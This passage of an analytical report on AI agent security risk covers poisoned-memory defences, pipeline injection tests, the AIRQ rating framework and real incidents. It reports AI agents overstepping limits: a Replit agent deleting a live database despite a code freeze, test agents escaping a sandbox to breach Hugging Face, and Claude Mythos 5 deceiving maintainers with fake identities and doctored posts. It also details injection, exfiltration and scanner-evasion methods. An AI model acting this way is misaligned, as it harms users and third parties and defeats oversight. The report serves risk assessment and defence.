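| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

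With the refined instructions, the models still saved what users asked them to save. But neither defence worked best on every model, so a result for one model is a poor basis for rating another.

Injection detectors did worse. Dash and colleagues tested four, and the best caught 67.7% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless text. It caught only 42.5% of attacks written as ordinary facts or records of past work. For example, a note about a supplier's new bank account contains no suspicious command and would be harmless if true.

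Another approach uses a separate model to save memories and gives it the user's question and the assistant's answer, but not the document. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of harmful agent actions, this cut the save rate from 91.5% to 46.5% for GPT-5.5, but only from 88.5% to 82.5% for DeepSeek, because an assistant can repeat the payload in its answer. The save rate also depended on the separate model, averaging 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the same conversations.

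Recording each memory's source would address the shop's problem more directly, since the software could refuse to pay into an account whose number came from an outside email. Dash and colleagues propose this but do not test it. Expiry dates have weaker support. They would limit a note that otherwise keeps working indefinitely, as in Letta, but the agent could later save a copy with a new date. Keeping separate memories for different kinds of work would prevent some spread, but most of the harm in *MemoryDojo* fell on the kind of task the attacker had targeted. Separating strangers' claims from verified supplier records would suit the shop better, though Yang and colleagues tested no defences.

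Agents do not reliably repair poisoned memory. Chen and colleagues asked agents to repair their memories without telling them which entry was false. The agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but they did so without losing any required legitimate memory in only 56.1%. With A-MEM and DeepSeek V4 Pro, that rate was 87.6% in OpenClaw and 21.2% in Hermes, so knowing which memory system is used is little help in predicting how well an organisation could recover. An organisation that knew when the attack happened could avoid this selective repair by restoring a backup from before it.

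### An injection passing through a pipeline

NVIDIA's AI-Q research assistant works in fixed stages. It searches documents and the web, summarises the sources, refines the summary and writes a final report. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, placed probes between these stages. Some probes inserted attacks into the user's request or the search results, and others scored the output of three later stages from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full success). They tested 21 attacks on each of 22 scenarios and repeated each test five times, for a total of 2,310 runs.

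| Where the attack entered | Mean score at first summary | Mean score in final report |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Search results | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Attacks in the search results lost 55% of their effect as they passed through the later stages, probably because each rewrite drops material unrelated to the topic. A malicious request from the user defines the topic, so rewriting would tend to keep it. The paper describes the two later stages as reducing the risk by 68% and 65%, but those figures match the scores only if they are the shares of risk that remained (0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 ≈ 0.17), which means each stage removed about a third.

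A partial success can count as 0.5, so the scores are not success rates. The probes also did not test whether the search would find a malicious page. Scores varied widely around the average. An attack that told the assistant to repeat its instructions from stage to stage never succeeded, while attacks in 19 of the 22 scenarios succeeded at least once. Adding a rule against unrelated links and text in the final report roughly halved the scores in the scenarios it targeted, but at least one attack in each still fully succeeded.

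AI-Q follows a fixed sequence and its tools are read-only, so Ghosh and colleagues' result is better evidence about document pipelines than about agents that choose their own tools and delegate work.

### Why ratings for single agents do not add up

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents and found that malicious content from another agent or a tool corrupted them more often than malicious content from a user. Peters-Gill and colleagues' three-agent test showed that a defence can work on each agent alone and still fail for the group. Their fix, separate channels for instructions and data, is a tested form of message validation, but it cannot verify that a bank account number is correct.

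The arrangement of the agents affects how far a false claim spreads. Suppose each handover has a 50% chance of passing the claim on. In a line of four agents, the claim reaches the last one 12.5% of the time. If the first agent instead writes to a memory that the other three read, the claim reaches each of them 50% of the time.

Adding up single-agent ratings can miss the main risk. Suppose an attacker hijacks the shop's mail agent once a year, but that agent can only write notes. A payment agent can send $50,000 but never reads outside mail. Rated alone, each has an expected loss close to zero, because the mail agent can do almost no harm and the payment agent is very unlikely to be hijacked. If the payment agent reads the notes and acts on one false note in five, the expected loss from the pair is $10,000 a year. The sum can also overstate the risk, as in AI-Q, where later stages weakened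 many attacks.

Human approval may not catch the combined action either. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a five-agent workflow can turn one decision into five approval requests, with no screen showing the whole sequence, though they do not measure the effect. At the shop, one person might approve the mail agent's note as routine bookkeeping, and another might approve the payment because it matches the note. An assessor would have to rate the path from the email to the payment as a single scenario. The most useful control may be a phone call to the supplier before the first payment to a new account.

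## Assessments of agents on the market

A company that buys an agent usually has to judge it from documentation, published vulnerabilities and any public code. The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), which the security vendor Adversa AI released in June 2026, assesses 100 agents in ten classes this way.

Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (AIRQ), call their assessment independent and vendor-neutral. All three are affiliated with Adversa AI, which benefits when buyers worry about agents, though people from OWASP, NIST and Cisco also contributed. Adversa AI publishes AIRQ's weights and formulas, so anyone can recompute a score and see what produced it, which is a better reason to take the ratings seriously than the claim of independence.

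### How AIRQ scores an agent

Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* defines three scales. Attack surface (how easily an attacker could compromise the agent) and blast radius each run from 1 to 10, and defence controls (the protections) runs from 0 to 15. A pipeline of AI models collects public evidence and calculates the scores, and people review the results it flags. The assessment does not involve attacking the agents, and the project's home page, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, tells buyers that AIRQ is not a penetration test.

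Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks*, for example, rates ten attack surfaces. Each gets 0 to 4 points for Claude Code's design, plus up to 2 for published evidence of attacks on the product, with the total capped at 5. The table groups these ratings.

| Rating | Attack surfaces | Combined weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | User input, tool execution, output processing, configuration | 42% | 2.10 |
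| 4 | External data, links to other agents | 22% | 0.88 |
| 3 | Memory, planning, orchestration | 28% | 0.84 |
| 2 | Reasoning | 8% | 0.16 |

The contributions add up to 3.98 out of 5, or 7.96 on the ten-point scale.

Blast radius has six factors, each rated from 0 to 4. Claude Code gets 3 for code execution, file access, network access and credentials, which together carry 70% of the weight, and 2 for autonomous action and deployment access. The weighted average is 2.7 out of 4, or 6.75 out of 10.

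Each of the five defence components is worth up to 3 points. Claude Code gets one point each for execution isolation, action controls and monitoring, and none for input or output screening, for a total of 3 out of 15.

A final formula combines attack surface (A), blast radius (B) and defence (D) into a composite score, on which higher is better:

Composite = B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

For Claude Code, the composite is 6.75 × (7.96 × 3 ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ 12.96, or 4.38. With a defence score of 7, which AIRQ treats as adequate, the composite equals the blast radius. A wider attack surface lowers the composite when the defence score is below 7 and raises it when the score is above 7.

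#### Judgement in the ratings

AIRQ's arithmetic is easy to check, but the ratings behind it are less consistent. They are supposed to reflect the default configuration and ignore optional controls. Claude Code still gets one point for isolation, although its sandbox is off by default, and one for monitoring, although the user has to turn logging on. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw Agent Security Risks* gives OpenClaw no isolation point for a sandbox that is also off by default. Without its two points, Claude Code's composite would be 3.20, and it would rank below OpenClaw (4.24) instead of above it.

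The extra points for published attacks also penalise products that researchers have studied closely. If two agents had the same design and only one had serious published flaws on every surface, their attack-surface scores could differ by four points. Neelou and colleagues tell buyers to read a clean record as "unexamined, not safe", but their formula gives the unexamined agent the better score. The scoring rule also makes no allowance for patches, although Anthropic has patched all ten vulnerabilities listed for Claude Code. The penalty has some basis, because past flaws may predict future ones, but it measures a product's history as well as its current state.

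### Why the composite is not residual risk

| Product | Attack surface | Blast radius | Defence | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.96 | 6.75 | 3 | 4.38 |
| OpenClaw | 8.58 | 9.25 | 1 | 4.24 |
| Claude chat assistant | 4.80 | 3.00 | 7 | 3.00 |

OpenClaw gets a better composite score than Anthropic's chat assistant, even though it is easier to compromise, can do about three times as much damage on AIRQ's scale, and has almost no default defences. The formula multiplies by blast radius, so an agent that can do more harm scores better if nothing else changes. If Claude Code's blast radius rose to 10 and its weak defences stayed the same, its composite would rise to 6.49, which counts as "Minimal Risk" in the framework.

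Adversa AI intends this to some extent. The composite is meant to show how much capability an organisation can adopt for the protection it gets, so it marks down agents with little capability. The score might help a buyer who wants a powerful agent, but it is the wrong number for a risk register. The labels make it easier to misread. Adversa AI's *Claude Agent Security Risks* labels the chat assistant's composite "Critical" but describes it as "moderate" in the adjacent comment, while the framework's bands put a score of 3 under "High". An assessor should use the three scales separately.

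### How the classes compare

| Class | Main source of exposure | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| General assistants | Memory and connected services | Mostly input screening; little isolation |
| Work copilots | Mail and files that the user can open | Among the strongest, except for output screening |
| Coding agents | Shell commands and project files that load automatically | Among the weakest; many rely on code review |
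| Browser agents | Web pages, read inside logged-in sessions | Vary widely; most send no activity records to security staff |
| Computer-use agents | The whole desktop | Among the weakest; no output screening at all |
| Conversational agents | Callers and customers | Input filters that can fail open under pressure |
| Custom workflow agents | Flows and credentials chosen by the customer | Thin, because the vendor cannot fix a customer's flow |
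| Business-process agents | Standing access to several business systems | Among the strongest, especially approvals and permissions |
| Platform operations agents | Live infrastructure, and logs that attackers can write to | The best monitoring; half have no input screening |
| Data engineering agents | Credentials for company databases | The smallest attack surface of any class |

Coding and computer-use agents have the widest attack surfaces, the largest blast radii and the weakest defences. Neelou and colleagues link this to how companies acquire these tools, which employees often install themselves without a security review. Work copilots and business-process agents inherit access rules, approval steps and audit logs from the enterprise software around them.

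The exact order of the classes is less reliable. Neelou and colleagues describe coding agents as the least defended class in one passage and computer-use agents as the least defended in another. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) ranks coding agents eighth of ten for defence, which would leave two classes below them. Adversa AI warns that its class rankings are not robust, since one unusual product can move an average.

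Averages also hide large differences within a class. Autonomous coding tools have an average attack surface of 8.1, against 5.6 for interactive coding copilots. Browser agents are so varied that Neelou and colleagues consider the class label nearly useless for choosing one. Some lower-scoring classes are safer only because they lack a capability. A conversational agent that cannot run code has a small blast radius, but connecting it to a tool that can run code could remove that advantage.

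A high defence total can also come partly from controls that record harm without preventing it. In 37% of the agents, logging is good but the other four defence components are poor. Separately, 38% of agents can complete an irreversible action before any monitoring could plausibly react. If a shop's agent sends a payment, the log helps establish what happened, but the shop may not get the money back.

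### What the headline percentages count

#### The lethal trifecta in 98% of agents

Only two agents, a general assistant and a data engineering agent, lacked the trifecta. AIRQ counts the trifecta by capability, even where controls make it hard to exploit, so this does not mean that 98% of agents would leak data to an attacker. The selection criteria also favour a high figure, because they exclude pure chatbots and require at least two agent features, such as tool use and persistent memory.

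The count also includes agents whose access to private data is optional. The profile of Claude's chat assistant lists Gmail, Google Drive and similar connections as its source of private data "in its documented default configuration", but the user has to add each of them. Having the trifecta raises the assistant's attack surface score, because its ten ratings alone would give it 3.8 and any agent with the trifecta gets at least 4.8.

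#### The 11% that are capable and well defended

AIRQ sorts agents into four groups using thresholds of 5 for attack surface and 7 for defence.

| | Defence below 7 | Defence 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface 5 or more | 40% | 11% |
| Attack surface below 5 | 16% | 33% |

Of the agents assessed, 44% met the defence threshold, four times the 11% that Help Net Security's headline implies. Three-quarters of these fell outside the 11% because their attack surface was too small, which is not a security failing. Some infrastructure tools missed the cutoff because their attack surface was just under 5.

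Only 11 of the 51 agents with a wide attack surface were well defended, compared with 33 of the 49 with a narrower one. The standard is modest, since an agent needs only 7 of the 15 available points to count as well defended. Claude's chat assistant meets it despite scoring one point out of three on each of input screening, action controls and output screening.

#### The 83% of defences without public verification

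Adversa AI gives a control the full 3 points only if outsiders can check public evidence for it, such as published tests or source code. A control supported by the vendor's technical documentation can earn 2 points, and one that the rater infers from the design can earn 1. Neelou and colleagues report that only 17% of the defence credits have public verification, and in their summary they describe the other 83% as resting on "no public evidence".

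That description is overstated, because AIRQ uses only public sources, and a vendor's published documentation is public evidence, though weaker. A lack of verification also does not show that a control is missing or broken. The report lists isolation among the hardest controls to verify, which is inconsistent with the high confidence the framework assigns to its isolation scores.

The evidence rule also affects the 11%. The table of evidence levels allows 2 points for a documented control, so a closed-source product could score up to 10 points for defence across the five components. But elsewhere the framework caps closed-source controls that outsiders cannot verify at 1 point. If raters applied that cap to all five components, the product could score at most 5 and never count as well defended, however good its controls were.

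Excluding monitoring, Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a vendor's security certificates and its agent's defences. Anthropic's two products had defence scores of 3 and 7 under the same company certifications. A certificate mostly covers how the company manages security, so a buyer would need to ask separately for test results showing that the agent's controls block attacks.

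### Sandboxing and the 76% figure

Neelou and colleagues report that, among agents that execute tools, sandboxing cuts residual risk about 2.6-fold and cloud or container isolation cuts it about 6-fold. These figures come from comparing AIRQ scores, which rest on documents and published research rather than on attacks, so an assessor cannot use them directly to reduce a likelihood. Neither the report nor the framework defines "residual risk", so nobody can reproduce the two ratios from the published formulas.

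Raising isolation from 0 to 3 points, with everything else fixed, multiplies the composite score by at most 1.86, which is too little to explain the ratios. They must depend on a different measure, on other differences between isolated and unisolated products, or both. For example, products that run in an isolated cloud service may also have better approvals or less access to begin with.

The rating rules also assume much of the benefit of isolation. An agent gets 1 point for code execution if it is limited to a sandboxed interpreter and 3 if it has a full shell with the user's privileges. Blocking the network by default similarly lowers its rated blast radius. An isolated agent therefore tends to get a lower risk score whether or not its isolation would withstand an attack. It is also puzzling that the framework gives its top isolation mark to a sandbox built on the operating system's own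 restrictions, above cloud or container isolation.

Controlled tests of the actual sandbox are a better basis for the shop's residual rating than dividing its risk by 2.6. The division would be a mistake because, as Neelou and colleagues acknowledge, isolation does not stop data from leaving through an approved channel. The same gap appeared in the MATRA ratings.

The claim that tool execution alone "explains" 76% of the variance in blast radius has a similar weakness. AIRQ's tool-execution rating covers shell access, file access and credential exposure, and so do three of the six blast-radius factors, which carry half of the weight. Adversa AI argues that this is not double counting, because one scale measures how easily an attacker reaches a capability and the other measures how much damage that capability allows. But an agent with no shell will still score low on both.

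If the three overlapping factors rose and fell exactly with tool execution, while the other three varied independently and by the same amount, tool execution would explain 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.15²) of the variance, or about 75%, because of the weights alone. Real ratings will not follow this pattern exactly, but the overlap is enough to explain a figure of 76%. Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* attributes the same 76% to tool execution and sandboxing together, which makes the claim even harder to interpret.

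It is still sensible to ask early whether an agent can run commands and what contains those commands, but the 76% figure is not independent evidence that the answers predict real damage.

### Shipped and configured versions

AIRQ scores an agent as the vendor ships it, but a buyer's risk depends on what its staff connect to the agent and switch on. Neelou and colleagues therefore recommend scoring every agent twice, as shipped and as configured. They report that the two scores for a single product can differ by more than the scores for whole classes of agents do.

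Claude Code again makes a useful example. Suppose a company turns on the sandbox, limits file access to the current project and allows connections only to approved domains. Under AIRQ's rules, the blast radius might fall from 6.75 to 4.5 and defence might rise from 3 to 5. If the company also disabled the setting that skips approvals, stopped users from permanently exempting commands and had someone monitor the logs, defence could reach 7. The product would move into the 11% without any change by Anthropic. (The composite would mislead here as well. With the sandbox changes alone it would fall from 4.38 to 3.71, a worse score for a safer agent.)

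Configuration can also make an agent more dangerous. A company that sells tools for building voice agents may secure its own platform well, but a customer's agent can still issue refunds through an account with broad permissions. People add connections to custom workflows over months of small edits and often leave old credentials in place. If a shop buys a business-process agent for its approval steps and then turns them off to answer customers faster, the vendor's good rating no longer applies.

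An agent's default settings can also change over time. AIRQ's profile of Claude Code describes permission prompts as the default, but by August 2026 Anthropic had made automatic approval the default in most plans. A rating therefore needs to include its date and the agent's version and settings.

#### An inventory of what an agent may do

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) extends the bill of materials, a list of a product's components, to cover an agent's authority, including its tools, credentials, memory, autonomy, approval rules and logs. Dutta and Moharir completed the inventory for 13 open-source agents, including coding agents, retrieval agents and multi-agent systems. Seven of the 13 combined high autonomy with powerful tools. Records for investigating an incident were generally poor, with average scores of 34.6 out of 100 for coding agents and 21.0 for retrieval agents.

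Dutta and Moharir also used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories to check whether an inventory has the entries a reviewer would need to notice each risk. The scenarios were not attacks. For instance, a reviewer needs to know what an agent's tools can do and which actions require approval to notice that it might send email without permission. AgentRiskBOM covered 100% of the applicable categories, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary software inventory. Since they designed both AgentRiskBOM and the scenarios, the result mainly confirms that ordinary inventories leave out an agent's permissions.

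The risk scores are better for ranking agents than for deciding which to approve. A second formula produced a similar ranking (correlation 0.73) but gave only 46% of the agents the same risk label. An organisation that approves agents by label could therefore reach different decisions depending on the formula.

The inventory is more useful for detecting changes. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the recorded configurations, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or disabling logs, and their software identified all of them. This is unsurprising because the software compares the same entries they altered, but a buyer needs this check. The shop could save the inventory of the version it approved, compare it with the inventory of each new version, and require a new rating when a refund tool appears or an approval step disappears. The comparison will miss unrecorded changes, so the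 shop should fill in the inventory from the agent's live settings wherever it can.

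## Incidents in deployed agents

Product ratings describe what could go wrong with an agent, while incident reports record actual failures, how they happened and which control should have prevented them. Some incidents are criminal attacks on real users. In others, researchers show that an attack would work, and the developer fixes the flaw before anyone is known to have been harmed. Agents have also done damage with no attacker involved. The table lists six well-known cases from 2025 and 2026.

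| Case | Date | Design | Kind of event | Documented harm | Control that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Retrieval assistant in office software | Researchers' demonstration | None | Filters for injected instructions and outgoing links |
| Amazon Q extension | July 2025 | Coding agent | Attack on a released product | None; the planted instruction did not run | Limits on a build system's access token |
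| Replit | July 2025 | Coding agent | Agent error | Deletion of a live database | Written instructions to the agent |
| OpenClaw skills | From February 2026 | Personal agent | Attacks on users | Skills that steal passwords and cryptocurrency keys; number of victims unknown | Marketplace screening |
| Hugging Face breach | July 2026 | OpenAI's agents in a security test | Unintended attack on a real company | Access to internal datasets and credentials | Network isolation |
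| Claude Mythos 5 test | July 2026 | Agent in a government security test | Unintended attack on real people | None found | Limits on internet use, and live monitoring |

### How malicious components reach an agent

A skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions and often some helper scripts. When a user installs one, the agent follows the instructions and runs the scripts with the user's privileges. The skills examined in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included a supposed calculator whose script gave an outsider full control of the user's computer. The attacker did not need a software flaw, because the user had already granted the access. An attack can also consist of the text file alone, since the agent treats it as instructions.

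When a coding agent builds or tests a program, it downloads the packages the program depends on, and installing a package can run code. A tool server often runs on a machine that someone else administers, so its operator can change what a tool does after the user has approved it.

A coding agent can also be attacked through a project it opens. *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a flaw in the software behind the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. If a developer opened a malicious project and clicked to trust it, commands in its configuration files could run automatically. People who work with other people's code see that trust request often. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.65.0.

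#### Malicious OpenClaw skills

In early February 2026, several security companies reported large numbers of malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the personal agent OpenClaw. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, a typical one offered something useful, such as help with trading, but required a set-up step first. That step sent the agent to a web page with an encoded command to run. The command downloaded a program that steals data from Macs.

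Other skills sent users' cryptocurrency keys to the attackers through Telegram. Some also scheduled a recurring task on the computer that kept the attackers' connection open after the user removed the skill.

ClawHub responded by scanning published skills, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May. Two of them repeated the set-up trick with a new server and a new data-stealing program. A third hid its payload in a file with 22 MB of padding, because many scanners skip very large files.

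The remaining two skills contained little that a malware scanner would recognise. One, called money-radar, instructed the agent to download a list of about 60 financial products and always use the publisher's referral links, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so a scan on the day of publication could not show what the agent would later recommend. The other instructed agents to send cryptocurrency to the publisher's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate the price of a token. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them.

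Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks, but it published the file hashes and server addresses so other researchers can check its findings. It documented what the skills did, but not how many people lost money.

#### Counting malicious skills

Estimates of the prevalence of malicious skills differ by a factor of more than 100. SC Media reported on Koi Security's audit of ClawHub, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a later count by Cisco. Liu and colleagues searched two other registries, and *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven, including ClawHub.

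| Source | Where and when | Malicious skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC Media, on Koi Security's audit | ClawHub, February 2026 | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| *SKILLLITE*, on Cisco's count | ClawHub, March 2026 | More than 800 | About 20% |
| Liu and colleagues | Two other registries, January 2026 | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries | 400 of about 150,000 | 0.27% |

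Most of the difference may come from a single campaign. Koi Security linked 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to the same attackers. Without those, 6 of the remaining 2,522 skills were malicious, or 0.24%, close to the figures for the larger collections. Liu and colleagues traced 54.1% of their cases to one actor, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) concludes that its 703 malicious ClawHub skills reflect a few large campaigns. The share of malicious skills therefore depends heavily on how many copies a few people upload, and it can change within days.

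The methods differ as well. Liu and colleagues searched for suspicious patterns and ran the resulting 4,287 candidates in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait. They reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157. A skill that matched no pattern, or did nothing harmful within the 60-second limit, would have passed as clean. *Technical Report* (2026) reports only 76 for ClawHub because its researchers confirmed each skill by hand and did not have time to check everything their detectors flagged.

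These figures give very different risks when used as probabilities. A shop that picked ten skills at random would have a 72% chance of getting at least one malicious skill at Koi Security's rate and a 1.6% chance at Liu and colleagues' rate. Neither number describes a real shop, since people choose skills by reputation and need, and malicious skills that nobody installs do no damage. None of the four counts is weighted by installations.

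*MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that claim to have security checks, so an assessor should give little credit to a skill for passing a marketplace's scan. Unit 42 recommends reading a skill's files line by line and comparing the agent's outgoing connections with those in the skill's documentation. The second check might catch a skill like money-radar, which had to contact its publisher's website every time.

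### Whose authority an agent uses

OpenClaw acts through its owner's accounts, which made the malicious skills more dangerous. Unit 42 notes that a skill can use the agent's logged-in sessions. If the skill sends a message or moves money, the request comes from the owner's account, and there is no obvious reason for the website to reject it.

An agent can use its user's login, as OpenClaw does, or have its own account. In either case it can become a confused deputy, meaning that it uses its access on behalf of someone who shouldn't have that access. For example, one shop's assistant used its own account to give a man his former wife's new address.

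If the assistant used an employee's login instead, it could open only what that employee can open, but a stranger could still hijack it by email and use the employee's access rights.

| | Borrowed login | Separate account |
|---|---|---|
| What a hijacker can reach | Everything the employee can reach | Everything the account allows, often data on all customers |
| Typical confused deputy | The agent obeys a stranger's text and uses the employee's rights | A user asks for data that only the agent may see |
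| What the log records | The employee's name, even for actions the agent chose | The agent's name, often without the person who asked |
| How to stop a hijacked agent | End the employee's sessions, which may interrupt their work | Disable the account, which stops the agent for everyone |

Giving an agent its own account is safer when it needs much less access than the employee has, but having it use the login of the person it works for can be safer when it serves many people with different rights. Some systems combine the two by issuing a short-lived token for each task. The token names both the agent and the person, and allows only what both may do. The former husband's request would fail under this design because his token would cover only his own orders. The token would not stop an injected instruction from misusing data the employee is allowed to read.

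#### The Amazon Q token

Automated systems also have identities, and the best-documented token case involved one of these identities. In July 2025 an attacker inserted an instruction to wipe data into the public source code of Amazon Q's extension for the code editor VS Code. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) dates the change to 13 July and reports that the attacker wanted to warn users about the product's security.

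AWS traced the attacker's access to a GitHub token in its build system's configuration. The token had excessive permissions, which let the attacker change the source code, and AWS's release process automatically sent the modified version to users. AWS then revoked the token, removed the malicious code and released a clean version, 1.85.0.

A build system usually needs only to read source code. A read-only token would have given the attacker only a copy of code that was already public, but write access let the attacker give instructions to a coding agent on other people's computers. A person reviewing each change before release might also have caught the attacker's change.

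The instruction did not run, apparently because the attacker made an error rather than because a control stopped it. Johnivan relays speculation that it could otherwise have put a million developers at risk. That is the number of Amazon Q users, so it is an upper limit on how many people could have been affected, not an estimate of damage. The incident was a supply-chain compromise for users and identity abuse for AWS. An organisation that rated only its agent's permissions would have missed this risk, because the excessive permission belonged to the vendor's build system.

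### Injection and memory attacks

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the standard example of indirect prompt injection in a widely used product. In June 2025 researchers showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak its user's data. The email's instructions were worded as if for a human reader, which helped them pass Microsoft's injection filter. When the user later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The hidden instructions made it put confidential information into an image's web address, and loading the image sent that information out.

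EchoLeak did not require the user to click anything in the email, but *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that the user did have to start a conversation with Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. The registry classes EchoLeak as a demonstration because no customer is known to have been harmed, although a paper about it has "real-world exploit" in its title.

Access control worked as designed but did not prevent the incident, because Copilot opened only files that its user was allowed to open. Preventing Copilot from loading external images would have stopped data from leaving by this route.

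Researchers have shown similar attacks on coding agents. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, a post on a security research blog, describes an injection that made the assistant leak secrets through DNS requests, the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) covers two other findings from the same blog, in which the assistant could run commands such as "find" and "grep" without asking for approval. These commands normally search for files and text, so they look harmless, but "find" can also start other programs. An approval rule based on a command's name can therefore allow actions it was meant to block.

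Much less has been reported about memory attacks on users. The closest cases are malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* collected from ClawHub. One, called project-init, attached itself to the agent's session events so that it stayed active in later sessions. In another, a helper script rewrote the agent's prompt. Like memory poisoning, both attacks persist into future sessions, but they change the agent's set-up and standing instructions rather than the facts it remembers.

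Attackers published these skills for real people to install, but there is no documented harm to a particular user. None of the cases matches the laboratory attacks in which a single email planted a false memory. Removing a malicious skill may leave its changes in place, so the owner also needs to check the agent's instruction files and scheduled tasks.

### Harm without an attacker

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database. The user had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. The event resembles the modelled mistake in which an agent cancels paid bookings, but the data loss was real.

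The only safeguard against the agent damaging the database was a written instruction. Replit later began separating development and production databases automatically, so the same mistake during development would destroy only test data.

#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Two much more elaborate cases followed in July 2026. Both happened in tests of models' hacking skills, so the agents had been told to attack something. But nobody had told them to attack the real organisations and people they targeted.

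OpenAI tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym (OpenAI, 2026). For these tests, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and left off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The models had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal relay server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, used it to move through OpenAI's research network, and reached a machine with internet access.

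The models then worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The intruder collected credentials there and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI confirmed that its models took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

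Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets. When it disclosed the breach on 16 July, it was still checking whether customers' data had been affected. It closed the routes into its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI reported the relay's flaw to its maker, tightened the security of its own infrastructure and deactivated the prototype. It also found that the models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

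SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents' speed and independence were new but their techniques were not. Defenders already know to isolate machines that run code and to watch the credentials that can turn a small intrusion into a large one. This is a fair reading of the steps, but the case weakens the common assumption that a sandbox with a single narrow opening is almost as secure as a closed one. Many coding agents need the same opening to install packages.

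#### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a test with far less isolation. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

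In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also tried to get people or their coding agents to run files it sent them. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

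AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Besides the model, AISI blames a mistake in some task descriptions that led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, the lack of any instruction not to deceive people, and the lack of live monitoring. AISI is adding network restrictions, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

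How far the case applies to ordinary agents depends partly on whether the model believed the maintainers were real. If it thought they were simulated, an agent that knows it is deployed might behave better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario to test this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was worse in Mythos 5.

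An organisation should therefore not count a model's correct answer about what is allowed as a control. AISI (2026) draws the same lesson for its own tests, which must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

The test conditions still limit what the case proves. Companies do not normally give a customer-service agent a hacking task, and publicly available models come with the safeguards that AISI turned off. Open internet access is much less unusual, since many coding agents routinely have it. AISI concludes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

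Anthropic identified four further incidents in 2026 in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. All four tests came from the same outside partner, so the incidents are better seen as results of a shared weakness than as four separate pieces of evidence about Claude.

### Why incident counts do not give likelihoods

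An assessor has to divide an incident count by the number of agents in use, or by the number of tasks they performed, to turn it into a likelihood, but nobody knows either number. Suppose a collection contains 40 incidents with coding agents and 4 with voice agents. If companies run a million coding agents and 10,000 voice agents, the rates are one in 25,000 and one in 2,500, so the incident rate is ten times higher for voice agents even though they have fewer incidents.

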